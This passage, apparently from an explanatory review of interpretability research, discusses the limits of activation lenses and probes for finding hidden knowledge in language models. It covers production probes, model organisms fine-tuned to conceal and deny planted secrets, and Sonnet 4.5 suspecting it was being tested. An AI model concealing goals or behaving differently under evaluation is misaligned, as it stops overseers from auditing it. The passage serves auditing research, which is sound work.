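A list without any worrying words is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and the patterns it finds make up less than a tenth of the activity in the model. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must have held the information in another form that the lens didn't pick up. The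 lens could miss things a model does by habit in the same way.

Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts. One of them was Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights.

### Probes in everyday use

Simple probes are already used outside research. The acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) thank colleagues for adding probes to production versions of Gemini.

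A good reason to use probes is that they need little computing power. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a little arithmetic, while a second language model would have to read the whole conversation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes a probe by McKenzie and colleagues that detects conversations with serious consequences, such as requests for investment advice. The probe did about as well as language models trained for the same job and used up to a million times less computing power.

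A probe like this classifies conversations by properties that any reader could see, such as whether the user is asking for investment advice. Its use in production shows that reading activations is practical at scale and takes little compute, but not that the same probes could recover a fact that the model withholds.

### Whether planted secrets resemble natural ones

Secrets that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to earlier work showing that brief extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of what a model represents. Cywiński and colleagues saw this effect in their first draft. Their models, like the quirky models, were fine-tuned only briefly, and they warn that longer training might spread a secret more widely through the network.

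Planted secrets can also be harder to find than natural ones, at least by asking. Most of these models had extra training to deny their secrets, and before that training, many of the AuditBench models readily revealed them when asked. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident might describe it when asked, unless its training had also rewarded concealment.

Researchers usually justify model organisms by saying that they can't measure how often a method succeeds without knowing what there is to find. That is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't show that the results carry over to deployed models. Sheshadri and colleagues addressed this problem better by varying the training. The benefit of internal tools disappeared when the training recipe changed, so a developer who had tested the tools only on the easiest recipe would have been too confident in them. Nobody knows which recipe is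 most like the training of a commercial model, so it seems safest to judge a method by its results on the hardest one.

The readings from Sonnet 4.5 address the worry more directly, because nobody had planted the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They also weaken the objection that elicitation research has little to do with deployed systems. But the published examples are cases where the lens found something. Researchers can't calculate how often it misses something without a list of what these models leave out of their output.
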